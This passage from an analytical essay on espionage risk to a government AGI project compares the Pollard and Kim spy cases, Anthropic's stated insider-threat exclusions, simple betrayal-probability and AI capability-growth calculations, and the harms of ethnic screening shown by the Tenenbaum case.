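Several of the clues in the table would be missing if the spy were an allied insider. Brazil reported Toebbe because it did not want what he was selling, but a government that has asked its own scientist for secrets will not turn him in. Contact with an attaché gave Kim away, but a British physicist on loan to the project could regularly see people from his embassy without raising suspicion. His colleagues might still notice him copying files he had no use for. The United States might also discover the spying by intercepting the ally's messages, as it did when Soviet telegrams exposed Fuchs. Although it is awkward, American spying on allies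 may be one of the better ways to check that they are keeping an agreement.

### What would have stopped Pollard and Kim

Most of the security lessons in the CIA assessment were old ones that the Navy had failed to apply. Applying some of them would have made less difference in Pollard's case than one might expect.

The Navy gave him access to compartmented intelligence in December 1979, before it had finished his background check. The assessors found no legitimate need for the hurry. But he passed the check eight days later, so waiting for it would only have delayed his access. A more thorough check might have found that he had no master's degree.

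Passing on Pollard's record would have helped far more. When he applied for his last post in August 1984, he left out his employment before October 1981, which included his disastrous time with Task Force 168. His old office vouched for his clearances without checking the files extensively. His new employer, the Naval Investigative Service, had itself investigated him in 1980 over his dealings with a South African attaché, in an operation called Swan Song. That case was not in the Service's open files, and the staff who remembered it did not know he had joined. The Service confirmed his permanent Top Secret clearance on 3 January 1985, less than three weeks before he carried the five suitcases out.

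Other warnings went no further than the people who received them. In the summer of 1984 a credit union wrote to Pollard's office about his unpaid loans, but neither the investigators nor the Navy's special security office heard about it. In early autumn 1985, at the height of his spying, he applied to rejoin Task Force 168. He turned up late and dishevelled, and said he had been busy all weekend freeing his wife from Irish Republican Army kidnappers. The unit rejected him, but nothing in the released assessment suggests that it warned his managers.

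The Navy could also have limited Pollard to the documents his job required, or at least noticed that he was taking others. His job was to analyze terrorism in North America and the Caribbean, and most of what he stole was unrelated to it. After his arrest, investigators used document receipts to help work out what he had taken. Anyone who had checked those receipts in the spring of 1985 could have seen that he was obtaining many documents about Syria and questioned why he needed them.

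A search at the door would have found the suitcases, but he had a courier card, so the guard would also have needed to check where he was going and what he was supposed to be taking there.

Pollard and his handlers worried about the polygraph, or lie detector. Eitan had told him to resign rather than take the test. Pollard told investigators that he might have moved next to the State Department's intelligence bureau, partly because it did not require a polygraph. The assessors concluded that the polygraph was useful as a deterrent, which is a weaker claim than that it reliably detects spies.

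Kim would probably have passed most of these checks. He had held access to classified information since 1979, according to the Defense Human Resources Activity, and no public account mentions an earlier problem. A review of his finances might have revealed his credit-card debt. Tighter limits on access would have worked better, because Kim ran a ship-tracking program and did not need other agencies' assessments of South Korean officials. The Navy could also have set its computers to alert someone when an engineer copied intelligence reports and deleted their classification markings. A bag search would have been less reliable, since a guard who opened one of his envelopes would have found unmarked pages.

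The same controls vary in how well they would protect an AGI project.

| Control | Pollard | Kim | Model weights | Remembered methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the background check first | A week's delay | Probably no effect | Little help | Little help |
| Pass on the whole personnel record | Would probably have kept him out | Nothing known to pass on | Helps if there is a bad record | Helps if there is a bad record |
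| Limit access to what the job needs | Would have stopped most of it | Would have stopped most of it | Strong | Weak for people working on the methods |
| Search bags and check couriers' errands | Would have stopped the bulk deliveries | Uncertain | Weak on its own | Useless |
| Compare what people open with their jobs | Would have exposed him early | Would have exposed him early | Strong | Shows who knew, not who told |

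Limits on access suit model weights because they are a small number of very large files, and few researchers need their own copy. A request for a copy should stand out more than a request for one extra report on Syria did. Bag searches are less useful because a drive that holds a whole model fits in a pocket.

These controls do much less to protect an idea that a scientist has learned at work. A project can limit a training method to people who need it and record who has read about it. But if a foreign laboratory is later found using the same method, the records will only give investigators a list of suspects.

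### Which insiders Anthropic says it can stop

Anthropic's public documents are fairly precise about which insiders its security covers. In May 2025 the company introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, starting with the Claude Opus 4 model. One aim, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), was to keep anyone from illicitly obtaining the model weights.

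That same month the company narrowed its security commitment. Its policy had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders (Anthropic, 2026).

"Sophisticated" referred more to a person's access than to his cunning. The term included anyone who had standing access to the systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access. The promise would therefore not have covered an allied scientist working directly on a model, from his first day, or an American colleague with the same access. It also would not have covered someone like Pollard or Kim, because he was working for a foreign state.

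Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, which announced the measures, said the company would keep improving its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats". Fifteen months later, such insiders were still out of scope, as were the most capable state hackers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report. It says the ASL-3 protections cover criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic said that no leading AI developer, itself included, was yet secure against sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers.

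An insider in the excluded group would still face obstacles. The commentary lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights, limits on how fast data can leave the network, and hourly sign-ins for people with special privileges. The public version of the risk report redacts caveats about six of these controls and doesn't identify which six.

The limit on outgoing data could be particularly useful because it slows theft over the network. If a network let out only one megabyte a second, sending out a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days, which would give a monitoring team some chance of noticing. The limit would not stop someone with physical access from carrying out a drive.

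In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic also described role-based permissions for access to training techniques. It planned to give researchers tools that worked without direct access to the weights, and to use fake weights as bait for intruders. Of these measures, role-based permissions are the closest to an intelligence agency's compartments. They limit how many people learn a training method, but employees with permission still know it.

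A lapse that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 gives some idea of how long a failure can go unnoticed. Contractors at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, and could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody had reached the weights.

In the second lapse, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons were off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors gave feedback. Outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations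 it had kept and found no worrying misuse.

Although neither lapse was espionage, in both cases the company had relied on someone else's vetting, as an AGI project would if it let allied governments vouch for their own scientists.

A government project could be stricter than a company, for example by cutting its computers off from the internet and searching everyone who left the building. But it would still have to let some people work on the model, and Anthropic does not claim to be able to stop people with that access.

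### Two illustrations

Two calculations illustrate why the time to discovery matters so much. The first assumes a rate of betrayal, and the second extends a trend that may not last, so neither is a forecast.

Suppose a project has 200 insiders, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of betraying it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay loyal for a year is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent, so the chance of at least one betrayal is about 18 per cent. Over five years, that chance rises to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

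The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. At 0.01 per cent, the chance of a betrayal within a year would be only about 2 per cent, while at 1 per cent it would be about 87 per cent. Even without allies, a project would still need to catch spies, because if it employed 2,000 Americans, each with the original 0.1 per cent chance, it would have about an 86 per cent chance of a betrayal in the first year.

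At the annual rate of 0.1 per cent, a project with 200 insiders can expect about one betrayal every five years. If each spy goes uncaught for 17 months, as Pollard did, someone will be spying on the project roughly a quarter of the time. If security officers catch each spy within a month, that share falls to less than 2 per cent.

The second calculation is of how much the secrets change while a spy is at work. METR, an independent AI evaluator, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would take to do it, and rates each model by the length at which it succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software.

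If the length of tasks that the best AI model can handle doubled every 3.6 months, it would double about 4.7 times during the 17 months Pollard spied, roughly a 26-fold rise. If the best model could handle one-hour tasks when the spying began, the best one at the end could handle tasks of about 26 hours.

This growth makes stolen secrets go out of date. Weights that a spy stole in the first month would be far behind the project's latest by the time he was arrested, whereas a 1984 study of Saudi forces would still have been mostly accurate in 1985. If he had stolen only once, the project might have regained much of its lead by then.

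The same growth makes it more harmful to leave him in place. Each new model he steals is better than the one before, so his last delivery may be worth more than all the others. Until he is caught, the government receiving the models can also use them, and a training method it learned early could improve every model it built afterwards. Meanwhile, American officials would be planning as though the United States still had its lead.

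At the same rate of growth, the task length would rise almost sixfold in nine months, about as long as Kim spied, but only by about a fifth in one month. Task length doesn't measure harm, and the doubling time could change. Still, a delay in catching a spy that was tolerable when the secrets were reports on Syria could span several generations of AI models.

### Screening by ancestry

Security officers could try to catch spies sooner by deciding in advance whom to watch. In October 1995 the Defense Investigative Service, which carried out background checks for the Pentagon, sent defence contractors a memo warning about Israeli espionage, with Pollard as the main example. The agency called Israel a "nontraditional adversary" and said that "strong ethnic ties" to Israel in the United States had helped Israeli intelligence officers collect secrets.

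The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil-rights group, protested that the memo impugned American Jews. JTA's *Defense Department Repudiates Memo Challenging Jewish Loyalty* reports that the Pentagon cancelled the memo and told its staff not to produce similar ones. Emmett Paige, an assistant secretary of defense, wrote that singling out ethnicity this way was "particularly repugnant to the department". The Pentagon attributed the memo to a low-level official, but Abraham Foxman, the League's director, was not satisfied and pointed out that writing security memos was her job. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Leaked Pentagon Memo May Affect Pollard Case*, the news came at a bad time for Israel's quiet efforts to free Pollard.

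The memo had some basis in fact. Clarke wrote in *Israel's Economic Espionage in the United States* that Israel, South Korea and Taiwan had all tried to exploit American ethnic groups that might sympathise with them. But where a foreign service looks for recruits is weak evidence of how many people there would help it. If one person in 10,000 would, an agency that watched the whole group would be watching 9,999 loyal people for every spy.

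Screening for foreign ties would also miss people. No public account mentions a family tie between Toebbe and Brazil, or between Schwartz and Saudi Arabia. Fuchs's German birth would have pointed investigators towards Germany, when he was spying for the Soviet Union.

Having ancestors from an allied country is also different from being a citizen of it. An American engineer whose parents came from Seoul has none of the duties to South Korea that a serving South Korean official has.

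David Tenenbaum, an engineer at the Army's tank command in Michigan, suffered from this kind of suspicion for years. He was an Orthodox Jew who spoke Hebrew, so he was his office's natural choice for projects with Israel, and he met Israeli officers as part of his job. In 1995 he proposed a joint project with Germany and Israel to improve the armour on light vehicles such as the Humvee.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Case of Mr. David Tenenbaum* (2008) describes a series of reports about Tenenbaum between 1992 and 1996. These included claims that he arranged his own travel to Israel and was too close to an Israeli liaison officer. The co-workers who made the first two reports withdrew or greatly softened their accusations when investigators questioned them.

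In October 1996 Army security officials briefed Tenenbaum's managers. In their slides, the officials repeated the early accusations without saying that the accusers had backed down. They also warned that Israel tried to exploit "nationalistic and religious tendencies", nine months after the Pentagon had disowned much the same idea. They listed as another concern that Tenenbaum kept asking to work in Israel through an exchange programme for scientists and engineers, which the Pentagon itself ran with Israel and more than a dozen other countries.

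The managers went ahead with an upgrade to Tenenbaum's security clearance and used the background check as cover for an espionage inquiry. In February 1997 he took a polygraph test that lasted about six and a half hours, with no recording and no observer. The examiner reported that Tenenbaum had admitted disclosing classified information, then destroyed his own notes. Tenenbaum denied making any such admission. The FBI watched his home and family around the clock and searched his house. Nobody had sealed the search-warrant papers, so the accusation soon became public.

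A year later prosecutors declined to charge him, for lack of evidence. The Army revoked his clearance anyway in 2000. In 2003 it restored the clearance and raised it from Secret to Top Secret, so it probably no longer thought he was a spy.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General concluded that Tenenbaum's religion was a factor in the investigations, and that they would probably have taken a different course without it. The Army defended its conduct, saying his suspicious behaviour and "deceptive responses" in the polygraph test led it to conclude he might be passing secrets to Israel, according to Associated Press reporting carried in Jews in Green's *US Army Defends Conduct in Tenenbaum Case*. Tenenbaum said in JNS's *Anti-Semitism in US Army* that he had spent decades in low-level assignments with no chance of advancement.

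The Army had reason to make some inquiry. The inspector general thought ignoring the reports would have been wrong, and Tenenbaum was more than seven months late with the paperwork to keep his access to secret programmes. But the accusations against him were much weaker than the one against Pollard. Pollard's co-worker had apparently seen him take classified material out of the building, which the officer in charge could check. Tenenbaum's colleagues mostly reported travel and contacts that were part of his job but looked more sinister than they were because of his religion.

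An AGI project with many foreign-born researchers could easily generate reports like those about Tenenbaum every week. Security officers who were busy with these reports would have less time for someone who was opening files he had no reason to see.
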